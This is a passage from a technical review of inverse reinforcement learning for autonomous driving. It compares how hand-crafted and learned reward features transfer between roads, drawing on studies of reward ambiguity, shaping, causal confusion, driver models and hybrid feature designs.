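| Separate network trained on 30% of local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |
| Separate network trained on 80% of local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |

The figures are root-mean-square errors, and the unchanged model's was above five seconds in both countries. But its average speeds were within 0.3 m/s of the local drivers' in every style group. If these results are right, a transferred model can have accurate average speeds while its safety margins are badly wrong, and a test that reported only speed or position might miss the problem.

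There are three reasons to be careful with these numbers. The sample cases for China and the United States have the same acceleration errors to four decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. German cars mostly drove at 15 to 45 m/s, while cars in the other two countries drove at 0 to 25 m/s, so congestion may explain some of the differences that Lu and colleagues attribute to culture. A drone recorded the German traffic, while cameras on buildings recorded the American traffic, so part of the American error may come from measurement.

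Two studies from 2026 test learned policies on roads absent from their training data. They bear on whether learned representations can still work on a new road, though neither study transfers rewards learned from people. *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) trains a model of human drivers at one intersection and tests it at another. On all five measures of interaction, its behaviour was closer to the real traffic than that of an existing model trained at the second intersection. One further training pass through data from the second intersection brought its results close to those of full training there. So learned features don't necessarily fail on a new road, at least when the road is of the same kind.

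The other study moves from intersections to highway merging in simulation. *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) combines a learned policy with a controller that repeatedly solves an explicit planning problem. The policy had never trained on merging. At the hardest level, the systems built on this controller completed 83.3% to 87.8% of merges, and the researchers credit the controller for the strong result. Something similar may have happened with the sampler in 2020, where the hand-written part probably accounted for much of the performance. The researchers add that speed adjustments the policy had learned at intersections could interfere with finding the best moment to merge.

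*Pride and Prejudice* makes a different claim about transfer. It uses NGSIM data, in which every driver is human, to fit rewards for communication between drivers, and argues that the same patterns hold between people and autonomous vehicles. As evidence, it reports an experiment in which human participants' evaluations correlated positively with the model's predictions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the weights were right or that they would hold on another road.

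### An experiment that could settle it

A fair comparison would hold everything constant except the features. It needs three rewards:

- a weighted sum of hand-crafted features;
- a network that takes the same hand-crafted features as input;
- a network that takes the trajectories of both cars, the map and the speed limit, and forms its own features.

All three would score the same candidates, sum over them to estimate Z, and choose their predictions from them. Comparing the weighted sum with the network that uses hand-crafted features would then show the effect of a more flexible reward, and comparing the two networks would show the effect of the features. This requires no new theory, because the sampling method's formula for Z also works when a network computes R.

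The researchers would train on all the merging roads except one, test on that one, and repeat until each road had been left out. Konstantinidis and colleagues drew on all 11 locations in INTERACTION, so far more than 80 drives are available. But because the test measures transfer between roads, five test roads provide only five observations, even if each one contains thousands of drives.

Training on several roads also has some theoretical support. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned from two or more experts transfers to any rules for how actions change the situation, if the experts share the same reward but act under sufficiently different rules. With only one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to those rules. Two ramps may not differ enough for the broader guarantee, but training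 on a single roundabout is clearly the weaker design.

Using a single dataset would also keep differences in measurement precision from affecting the test. Song chose highD over NGSIM because highD's measurements are precise enough to use without heavy preprocessing. If researchers fitted a jerk weight on one of these datasets and tested it on the other, much of the apparent failure could come from measurement error in the camera data.

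Each reward should also be compared with a version trained on the test road itself. The difference between their errors is the loss from transfer, and it excludes error that arises because the road is hard to predict. The experiment would also need two simple baselines to judge whether an error of 0.07 metres is good: a reward that scores all candidates equally, and a prediction that the car holds its speed.

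The amount of training data should vary, for example from 80 drives to 800 and then 8,000, with the same drives for all three rewards. Each network should be trained several times, because different runs can produce different rewards.

The candidates should start where the human started and end in the same lane, but not necessarily at the same point. Some should collide, to check whether the reward ranks a collision above a safe merge, a failure the 2020 test could not detect. The last stage would be closed-loop, with simulated drivers who react when the car cuts in. Those drivers could be trained on the test road, since they are part of the test and not the reward being tested.

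If the network with raw inputs did badly after 80 drives but caught up after 8,000, the 2020 result was mainly due to the amount of data. If it matched the others on the training roads at every dataset size but still did worse on the roads left out of training, the features would be the best explanation.

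## Why a reward that fits one road can fail on another

A learned reward can fit one road and fail on another for at least four reasons: several rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well, the same action may have different consequences on the new road, the reward may depend on the wrong inputs, or the engineers may have made a wrong assumption about how drivers decide. Hand-crafted features don't fully protect against any of these. Wu and colleagues blame guided cost learning's poor generalisation on its features, which people can't interpret. That can't be the whole explanation, because a car drives the same way whether or not anyone can interpret its features.

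### When several rewards fit equally well

Suppose that on one roundabout, closeness and lateral acceleration always rise together, because a driver who enters just ahead of another car has to take the bend faster. Call these features c and l, and scale them so that they are equal on every drive. All three of the rewards −2c, −2l and −c − l then give any particular drive the same score, and therefore the same probability, so recordings from this roundabout cannot distinguish between them.

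On a straight ramp, lateral acceleration is zero. Suppose a driver there has to choose between a tight gap (c = 0.9) and an ample one (c = 0.1).

| Reward | Score of tight gap | Score of ample gap | Probability of tight gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2c | −1.8 | −0.2 | 0.17 |
| −2l | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −c − l | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.31 |

All three rewards use hand-crafted features that mean the same thing on every road, yet their predictions for the tight gap differ by up to a factor of three. The difference matters even more in a planner, because it always picks the highest-scoring drive. Under −2l, even the smallest bonus for speed would make the planner choose the tight gap every time.

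Ten thousand more drives around the roundabout would leave the three rewards tied, and a test on held-out roundabout drives would give them identical results. Regularisation doesn't help much. The L1 penalty is the same for all three, because the absolute weights add up to 2 in each case. An L2 penalty is smallest for −c − l, but only because that reward spreads the weight evenly. A few drives on the straight ramp would help far more. If five drivers there all chose the ample gap, their choices would be about 13 times as probable under −2c as under −2l.

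In real traffic, the two features wouldn't be perfectly correlated. If their correlation among the drivers' alternatives were 0.99, the data would determine both weights, but estimating them to a given precision would take about fifty times as many drives as with uncorrelated features. This may explain why the speed and jerk weights were unstable in Sun and colleagues' courtesy study.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the rewards that explain the same behaviour the *feasible set*. The set contains many rewards even if we know exactly how the demonstrator acts, and they can lead to different behaviour in a new setting. Some methods pick one of them. Others minimise the shortfall, which is the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour, either in the worst case or on average over the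 set. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average, and show that planning with the average reward does this. They also show that a common, seemingly neutral way of weighting the rewards favours some behaviours over others.

Neither the worst-case rule nor the average rule guarantees careful driving. Suppose the tight gap saves time worth 1 point under all three rewards in the example. Taking the tight gap then loses 0.6 points if the true reward is −2c, and waiting for the ample gap loses 1 point if it is −2l. A worst-case rule that has to commit to one gap therefore selects the tight one. The average rule does too, because the average of the three rewards is −c − l, under which the tight gap wins by 0.2 points. Both rules limit the loss of reward, so a near miss counts only as much as the candidate rewards penalize it.

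Ambiguity is probably a bigger problem for learned features. An engineer with six hand-crafted features can calculate the fifteen correlations between them before training and look for roads where strongly correlated features no longer vary together. A network with thousands of parameters can substitute far more quantities for one another, and nobody has a list of them to check.

### When the same action has different consequences

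The *dynamics* are the rules for how a situation changes after each action, including how other drivers react. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* points out that the way other drivers reason changes how the interaction unfolds. So two ramps with the same shape have different dynamics if drivers let others merge on one but not on the other.

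Changed dynamics can expose an ambiguity called *potential-based shaping*. Shaping gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. (If future rewards are discounted, Φ(s′) is multiplied by the same discount factor.) Over a whole drive, all the potentials cancel except the first and the last. Drives that start and end in the same situations gain the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the reward contains the extra term. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

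In this form, shaping is harmless under any dynamics. It becomes a problem when the learned reward depends on the situation and the action but not on what happens next. Such a reward can still contain the shaping term, because on the training road the action predicts what happens next. The term then rewards the action regardless of what it leads to.

Suppose a driver can either pull into a small gap or wait, and on the training road the car behind always brakes. People's true reward is −1 for ending up in front of a car that brakes, −4 for ending up in front of one that doesn't, and −2 for waiting. The fitted reward matches the true reward except that it includes a potential of 4 for being in front of a braking car.

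| Outcome | True reward | Fitted reward for the action | Fitted reward for the situation that follows | Fitted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose in, other car brakes | −1 | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Wait | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Nose in, other car doesn't brake | −4 | +4 | −4 | 0 |

The fitted reward is exactly right on the training road. On a road where nobody brakes, nosing in still earns the 4 points, but the situation that would cancel them never occurs, so the planner noses in even though people would prefer to wait.

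Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give conditions under which adversarial IRL avoids this. They call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. To achieve this, they make the learned reward depend only on the current situation. In the example, this rules out the 4-point bonus, because the situation before the merge is the same whether the driver noses in or waits.

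They also require the dynamics to be *decomposable*. Roughly, this means that a chain links any two situations, and each pair of neighbours in the chain could both follow from the same situation. Traffic that alternated strictly between two sets of situations would fail this condition, and one could then add a point to the reward in one set and subtract a point in the other without changing any choice.

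*f-IRL* (2020) restates the result that the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the situation and the dynamics are decomposable. Conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all possible dynamics must depend on the situation alone. *f-IRL* describes decomposability as a mild condition that all its test environments could meet. However, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies cases where the method can't recover a transferable reward even though the dynamics are decomposable. It replaces decomposability with a condition on the matrix of transition probabilities, which in effect requires that the only functions of the situation whose average never changes from one step to the next are constants.

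For driving, the assumption about the true reward is harder to meet. People dislike hard braking and jerk, which depend on actions. An engineer can handle this by including the car's current and previous accelerations in the description of the situation. But the description must also include everything else drivers care about, and some of it, such as other drivers' intentions, isn't in the recordings.

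Demonstrations under several dynamics can also resolve the ambiguity. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which dynamics to collect them under. They derive a two-part bound on the reward lost from using the learned reward under new dynamics. One part shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations under the training dynamics cannot reduce the other part, which comes from aspects of the reward that matter under the new dynamics but have no effect on behaviour under any of the training dynamics.

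The bound assumes a finite number of situations, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and demonstrators who are optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the demonstrators fall short of that, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

Villin and colleagues tested their method on small random problems with 20 situations and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations. Some methods could use ten training dynamics, while the others used only one. The table shows the worst loss of reward over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" column, the ten training dynamics differed from one another about equally.

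| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, dynamics chosen for what they would reveal | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, ten dynamics in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME, a method that imitates experts across varied dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |

IRL did worse than behavioural cloning in both columns when it had only one set of dynamics to learn from. This contradicts the old claim that a reward carries over better than copied actions, at least on these toy problems. IRL did better only when its demonstrations came from varied dynamics. In the evenly varied case, variety also mattered more than inferring a reward, since RIME lost far less than IRL trained on a single set of dynamics.

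In another experiment, with 100 random mazes, Villin and colleagues' selection rule needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. The rule often chose mazes with no reachable goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all places other than the goals were worth the same. In the roundabout example, a roundabout with no other cars would be similarly informative, because closeness is then zero but lateral acceleration still varies with speed.

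Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, open with the example of using demonstrations from a closed test track to learn a policy for city streets. They derive a bound on the reward lost in the new environment. The bound falls with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data from both environments. Their method needs recordings of how situations develop in the new environment, but not demonstrations of good driving there.

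The guarantee requires that demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model, that the data cover the situations good behaviour leads to in the new environment, and that the sets of functions the method searches contain the correct ones. Someone must also settle the ambiguity in advance by fixing the average reward of some reference behaviour in every situation. For example, an engineer might declare that holding a constant speed always scores zero. But holding speed near the end of a ramp isn't neutral, and if the declared value is wrong, the guarantee applies to the wrong reward.

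Hao and colleagues also compared learning the reward first and planning afterwards with doing both together. They used a simulator of sepsis treatment, with 2,500 recorded episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the new one. The joint method reduced the squared error in estimated action values from 5.4 to 3.2, but the reward lost by the resulting decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

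Changed dynamics are more likely to cause problems for learned features, because a network that receives both the situation and the action can represent almost any shaping term. Wu and colleagues' short list of squares and gaps is unlikely to produce one by accident. But hand-crafted formulas can also contain assumptions about the dynamics. The two gap features, for example, assume that cars keep a constant speed. Where drivers usually brake for merging cars, these features overstate how close the cars will get, and the fitted weights will be smaller to compensate. Those weights will be too small on a road where drivers don't brake.

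### When the reward depends on the wrong inputs

A network can learn the wrong reward even when the data contains some evidence against it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using preference comparisons, in which each label marks the better of two trajectories. The results are relevant here because the preference model uses the same exponential formula as maximum-entropy IRL, applied to two candidate trajectories. But none of the data came from driving, so the results don't show how often the problem occurs there.

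The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward. They trained an expert on that reward, mixed in different amounts of random action to get better and worse trajectories, and labelled 52,326 pairs of trajectories according to the true reward. They fitted a neural-network reward to the labels, tested it on pairs of new trajectories, and then trained a policy to maximise the learned reward.

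| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so poor training didn't cause the failures. In reaching, for example, the failing policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

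In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy could increase the speed far beyond anything in that data. In the feeding task, the network learned to reward a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two were hard to tell apart in the training data because most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, but the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head.

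The same confusion could happen with speed. If nearly everyone in a roundabout drives below the limit, "closer to the limit" and "faster" rank the drives in the same order. A network could learn either, and if it learned "faster", it would reward speeding on an open ramp. Wu and colleagues' squared speed feature prevents this, but Huang and colleagues' hand-crafted speed feature doesn't.

Test accuracy was a poor guide to whether a learned reward was safe to optimise. When Tien and colleagues added some kinds of random error to the preferences, test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse policies than rewards with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. In the reaching task, performance got steadily worse as the researchers left in more irrelevant inputs.

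Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward network for the feeding task had no input about the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without this input, so the input was needed to learn the reward but not to feed the patient. Similarly, recordings for learning a driving reward may need to include information that a planner doesn't need, such as a lorry that blocked the driver's view.

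In the scratching task, the network's inputs contained all the necessary information, but the network did not learn to combine it, even with more data or a larger network. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added a hand-written input that recorded whether the robot had scratched.

The environment didn't change in these experiments. The policies reached unfamiliar situations by maximising the learned reward, so a planner could do the same even on the road where its reward was learned. The risk is smaller if the planner only ranks a fixed set of ordinary-looking drives, as Wu and colleagues' sampler would provide, because none of those drives would be as abnormal as the spinning arm.

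A location can also be a misleading cue. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built grid tasks with misleading cues of this kind. In one task, the goal was usually in one place during training but could be elsewhere in the test. Across the tasks, average performance depended mainly on how many of the five training runs had learned the wrong goal. A driving reward that takes a map of one roundabout as input could similarly learn to favour a stretch of road because of where it is. A reward that uses only the usual hand-crafted features could not.

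Misleading inputs are therefore mainly a risk for learned features. Missing inputs affect both kinds, but they are a bigger problem for hand-crafted lists because those lists also leave out things that the recordings contain.

### When the model of the driver is wrong

To infer drivers' preferences from their choices, we have to assume something about what they expected to happen. Suppose drivers at a ramp go first half the time, and going first saves time worth 1 point. Closeness is 0.1 if they wait. If they go first, it is 0.2 if the other driver brakes and 0.9 if not. Because they choose each option equally often, going first and waiting must have the same score. The penalty per unit of closeness must then be 1.25 points if they expect the other driver not to brake, and 10 points if they expect braking.

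Suppose drivers expect no braking, but an engineer assumes they do expect it. The engineer's penalty is then eight times too large. Predictions for this ramp will still be correct, because the wrong expectation and the wrong weight cancel out. On a faster road, braking might reduce closeness only to 0.6. The engineer's model would then predict that drivers go first 2% of the time, but real drivers would still go first half the time because they never expected braking. A planner using this model would wait far more than people do.

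*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* found a bias towards safety and comfort in real merges, which is a similar distortion. The researchers trained on 30 forced merges and tested on 15. They describe drivers by how many steps ahead each driver reasons about the others. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects, a level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0, and so on. They fitted weights for progress, comfort and safety separately for the merging car and the car already in the lane.

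They compared three methods that used the same features but made different assumptions about the drivers. Their own method inferred each driver's level along with the weights. The second assumed that every driver was at level 1. The third assigned the roles of leader and follower in advance and let each driver know the other's actual trajectory.

| Assumption | Distance from the human trajectories | Decisions to yield or go predicted correctly |
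|---|---|---|
| Levels inferred | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone at level 1 | 17.38 | 73% |
| Roles fixed in advance | 24.02 | 60% |

The test set is small, and the percentages correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15.

When the researchers inferred the drivers' levels, the merging driver balanced all three aims, while the driver in the lane cared more about progress and comfort, which is plausible for someone with the right of way. When they assumed that everyone was at level 1, both drivers' weights were biased towards safety and comfort. In one recorded merge, both drivers accelerated at first, but the level-1 model had both cars trying to yield until the approaching end of the lane forced the merging car to go. With fixed roles, the weights for the driver in the lane ended up in one of two clusters, one emphasising safety and the other progress, depending on the initial weights.

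Nobody knows these drivers' true weights, so the researchers could identify a bias only by comparison with their own method. They tested whether their method recovers known weights, but the simulated drivers in that test followed the same model of levels that the method uses. They call the comparison with the other methods a sanity check. Their method also assumes that a driver's level stays constant, but they noticed that real drivers may compete for the advantage at the start of a merge, so even the better model is probably wrong at that point.

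All the merges came from one site, so the study doesn't measure how much a wrong driver model harms transfer. It does show that good features don't protect against a wrong driver model, because all three methods used the same hand-crafted features. Learned features are probably at greater risk, since a flexible network can fit the driver model's errors more closely, and those errors may differ on another road.

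## Designs that combine chosen and learned features

Some designs fall between a short list of formulas and a network that starts from raw trajectories. In these, people supply the parts from which an algorithm builds features, fix the features but let the weights vary, or give a network a hand-written cost function as its starting point. Few tests of these designs used new roads, and the older tests ran in simple simulators.

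### Why a weighted sum fails near police cars

Suppose drivers go fast on an open road but slow down near a police car. Let F be 1 when the car is fast and 0 when it is slow, and let N be 1 when police are near and 0 otherwise. A reward that is a weighted sum of these features has the form R = aF + bN. On the open road drivers prefer going fast, so a must be positive. Near police they prefer going slow, but N is 1 at either speed, so bN cancels out of the comparison and a must be negative. No value of a meets both conditions. A heavy penalty on N could even make a planner drive faster near the police car, because passing it sooner shortens the time spent near it.

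If police are near 10% of the time and drivers go fast the rest of the time, the best-fitting a is about 2.2. The model then predicts a 90% probability of going fast everywhere, including next to police cars. This matches the average on that road, but on a road where police are near half the time, drivers go fast 50% of the time and the model still predicts 90%.

A feature that is 1 only when both F and N are 1 solves the problem. With a weight of 3 on F and −6 on the new feature, the probability of going fast is 95% on the open road and 5% near police. Merging probably involves similar preferences, since hard acceleration makes more sense near the end of a ramp than at its start. An engineer can write such combinations by hand, as Song did for cut-ins, but fifteen features form 105 pairs, and some preferences may depend on three or more features.

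### Building features from supplied parts

Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) automated the search for combinations with FIRL (feature construction for IRL). People supply a large collection of simple components, such as yes-or-no tests of speed, lane and distance to a police car. The algorithm alternates between finding rewards that explain the demonstrations and fitting a decision tree to those rewards. Each branch of the tree joins components with "and", so "fast and near police" can become a feature.

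In their highway simulator, an "outlaw" driver went fast except near police. The table compares imitations of that driver by several methods. The feature gap is the distance between the average features of the learned driving and those of the expert's driving.

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Feature gap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 24.2% | 0.027 | 2.376 |
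| Boosted features, starting from a speed feature | 24.8% | 0.073 | 2.538 |
| Maximum-margin planning (linear) | 27.2% | 0.096 | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method (linear) | 39.3% | 0.164 | 1.055 |
| Random | 41.4% | 0.184 | 1.053 |

FIRL and the boosted method have nearly the same error rate on single actions. The boosted method also builds new features but has no proper way to discard irrelevant ones, and Levine and colleagues report that its policy frequently sped near police cars. When it learned from a second, "lawful" driver, who avoided speeding in the right lane, the boosted policy matched the driver's average speed of 2.410 exactly but still sometimes sped in that lane.

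The group demonstrated the policies on a new stretch of the simulated highway, which is a fairly mild test. They claim more broadly that the features can transfer a reward to any environment where the components are well defined. For example, "near a police car" is defined on every road, but "in the middle lane" is undefined on a ramp because there is only one lane.

FIRL did less well in a harder test by the same researchers, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They scored each learned reward on its training highway and on four new random ones, and repeated each test eight times. On the police task, their new Gaussian process method did only modestly better than FIRL and linear rewards on the training highways, but much better on the new ones. They conclude that the older methods had learned a reasonable reward in terms of the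 wrong features. FIRL also assumes an optimal demonstrator, and in a related grid task it learned an overly complex reward under which the demonstrator's mistakes were optimal.

A *Gaussian process* predicts the reward of a new situation from the rewards of stored situations, giving more weight to similar ones. People supply the features, and training determines how much a difference in each feature matters. For situations unlike any stored one, the prediction returns to zero. That could be dangerous if familiar driving mostly has negative rewards, because a planner would then favor unfamiliar situations. The process also gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Levine and colleagues suggest using it to avoid situations where the reward is poorly known, but their method used only the average prediction. They also say they chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards (weighted sums of features),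 and that they would expect a linear reward to do about as well when good features are already known.

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, stacked several Gaussian processes so that the first layers turn the supplied features into new ones. In one of their tests, each cell of a grid contains a red or blue dot, and a cell's reward depends on the nine dots in and around it. The reward is +1 for four blue dots, −1 for five and 0 for any other number. Similar inputs are therefore a bad guide to similar rewards, because changing one dot can flip the reward from +1 to −1, while two neighbourhoods with a reward of +1 can differ in eight of the nine places.

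The single-layer and deep methods both did well on the grids that supplied the demonstrations, but the deep method did much better on new grids. The learned features transferred better than the supplied ones here, so learned features do not always transfer worse. However, the new grids used the same rule and the same kinds of input, so the experiment did not test a change like that from a roundabout to a ramp. Jin and colleagues also tested simulated highway driving, where their policy was the least likely to speed near police, but they report the reward lost on that task only for training.

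*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a compact neural network where FIRL uses a tree. The network's structure evolves to suit the task, and its hidden units can act as constructed features.

### Fixed features with changing weights

The main evidence against using a short list of features with one set of weights comes from real driving. Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, argue that a single linear reward does not generalise across driving situations. People keep close to the middle of the lane on a straight road but accept larger deviations on a winding one. A single weight on distance from the centre will therefore be too small for the straight road or too large for the winding one.

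Their design has 15 hand-crafted features. Seven describe the car's motion, including acceleration, jerk and delay in changing lanes. Four describe its surroundings, such as the distance to the centreline and to kerbs. The other four help select among whole candidates, for example by how much progress they make and how much room they leave to manoeuvre. A network chooses the 15 weights anew in every planning cycle:

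1. The planner samples a large set of candidate trajectories and computes their features.
2. The network receives the 15 features of every candidate, along with eight numbers describing its steering and acceleration. Five blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a pooling layer, condense this information. Eight fully connected layers then relate the candidates to one another.
3. The network outputs 15 weights. The system averages them with those of recent cycles, to avoid sudden changes, and the planner uses the result in its next cycle.

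The network has to infer the situation from the car's possible next moves, because it receives no camera image or map. For instance, if every move that keeps the car on the road has high lateral acceleration, the road probably curves.

Training computes the usual maximum-entropy gradient for the weights and adjusts the network's parameters to move its output in that direction. Rosbach and colleagues sampled the candidates once, before training, as Wu and colleagues did a year later. The candidate closest to the human's drive served as the demonstration.

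The data came from three drives by a prototype vehicle around one course in central Hamburg. The researchers split the course into training and test segments, and each set covered four situations. They compared the network to a single linear reward, to a separate linear reward fitted to each situation, and to a mixture that sorts the demonstrations into clusters and learns a linear reward for each cluster.

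During training, the expected distance between the chosen trajectory and the human's fell by 78% with the network, 74% with the mixture and 60% with the single linear reward. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the network was the most likely to choose human-like drives. The percentages alone don't establish this, because the methods started from different distances, and the network and the mixture both started high. If the single linear reward started at 55% of the network's distance, a 60% fall would leave both at the same final distance.

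The test results, which cover 860 planning cycles, are more informative. Each entry compares the network's average distance from the human drive with that of an alternative.

| Situation | Against the mixture | Against a linear reward for that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 21% lower | Similar |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% lower | Similar |
| Stopping and starting at lights | Similar | 13% lower |
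| Following a lane | Higher | Higher |

The separate linear rewards had an advantage because someone had labelled the situation for the system. The network had to distinguish the situations without labels, and it still matched or beat the linear rewards in three of the four. This is good evidence that one network can replace a set of hand-labelled rewards. It is weaker evidence against a single linear reward, because the numerical test comparisons don't include one fitted to all four situations. The case against a single linear reward relies on the training results and the group's earlier experience with such rewards.

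The network did worst at following a lane, the simplest of the four tasks. Its weights for that task varied a lot from one cycle to the next, and the researchers wanted to reduce this variation in future work.

Changing the weights with the situation can have the same effect as adding combined features. Suppose the weight on distance from the centreline, c, should be 3 on a straight road and 1 in a sharp bend. If k is 0 on the straight and 1 in the bend, the penalty is (3 − 2k)c, or 3c − 2kc. A reward with fixed weights could express the same preference if its feature list included kc. The Hamburg results are therefore evidence against a short list with fixed weights, but they don't show whether a longer hand-written list would do as well. To write that list, an engineer would have to think of kc and every other combination that matters.

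All the test segments were on the same course, so the study tested transfer to other parts of a familiar route. The researchers also turned off prediction of other road users' intentions, as they had in their earlier study. The results provide little evidence about how the weight on a gap should change between a roundabout and a freeway ramp.

On an unfamiliar road, the 15 features would keep their meanings, but the network might choose bad weights. Its final layer doesn't restrict the signs of the weights, so in principle it could reward being close to an obstacle instead of penalizing it. Such an error would be easier to catch than one inside a network that scores trajectories directly, because an engineer can log the 15 named weights and reject values outside an agreed range. The weights also depend on the whole set of candidate trajectories, so replacing the planner's sampler could change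 the reward even on the same road.

Recent work still uses both fixed and changing rewards. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes learning a separate objective for each scenario as an alternative to a single one. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) learns a reward, then uses it to train a network that models how the scene will develop. It tests the method on a quarter-scale car and a full-size Volkswagen Passat. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) keeps fixed features and fits one set of weights to drivers' choices among a planner's candidates. It requires every penalty weight to be zero or positive, so the weights cannot change sign as they can in the Hamburg network.

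### Starting a network from a manual cost

People can write a complete cost function, rather than a fixed set of features, and train a network to improve on it. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) first trained a network to reproduce a hand-written cost function, then refined the network with maximum-entropy IRL.

The dataset in *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) contains over 25,000 short drives by 13 people in Milton Keynes. They drove a modified golf cart on walkways and cycle lanes, so the data cover urban driving without road traffic. Laser scanners measured the surroundings, and the system divided a square of 25 by 25 metres into 10,000 cells. The network gave each cell a cost based on its average height, its variation in height and whether any scan had reached it.

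IRL alone trains such a network unevenly. The gradient depends on how often people and the planner visit each cell, so cells that neither visits provide no training signal. A 15-metre drive crosses only about 60 of the 10,000 cells. The manual cost gives the network a target for every cell and can generate unlimited labels from laser data without human work.

| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Distance from human paths |
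|---|---|---|
| Manual | 56.4 | 0.286 |
| Network from a random start | 47.5 | 0.218 |
| Network from the manual cost | 46.8 | 0.182 |

Lower is better in both columns. Most of the improvement in likelihood came from learning from people. The manual start added less than 2%, but it cut the distance from human paths by a further 17%. It also made the network better at distinguishing drivable paths from artificial paths that ended in a collision. On that test, the network with the manual start rejected nearly as many of the collision paths as the manual cost did, and it accepted many more of the drivable paths.

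The refined network could also correct errors in the manual cost, which marked a cell as an obstacle if the heights measured in it varied too much. That rule could wrongly mark slopes and underpasses, where the laser hits both floor and ceiling, and could miss stairs. In the examples Wulfmeier and colleagues show, the refined network treated slopes as drivable and stairs as obstacles. In places that neither people nor the planner had visited, the network should stay closer to the manual cost, which seems a better default than the output of a randomly initialised network. All the learned costs still showed false obstacles about 13 metres ahead, because the demonstrations ended there.

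Wulfmeier and colleagues chose their test drives at random from the same collection as their training drives, so they did not test in a new place. The drives averaged about 15 metres, so 25,000 of them add up to some 375 kilometres, but the vehicle had covered only a little over 120 kilometres. The drives therefore overlapped heavily, and most test drives probably shared ground with a training drive.

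Their comparison of sensor faults is more relevant to changed conditions. With the threshold set to reject every colliding path, the manual cost also rejected 44% of drivable paths, and the best network rejected 21%. After a one-degree error in one scanner's angle, the manual cost rejected 97% and the network 53%. This shows that a hand-crafted feature can fail badly when its input changes slightly. However, the network appears to have trained on data with the same fault, so it could adapt to the fault while the manual cost could not.

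The 2026 scoring networks that learn mainly from NAVSIM's formula go further in the same direction.

### Features taught by a person

People can also teach a feature without writing its formula. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) does this with a robot arm, using a method called FERL. To teach the arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it away. FERL assumes that the feature's value falls steadily along this *feature trace*, so a trace of ten positions gives 45 pairwise comparisons without the person assigning any numbers. A network learns the feature from several traces, and the robot then learns the feature's weight from demonstrations or corrections.

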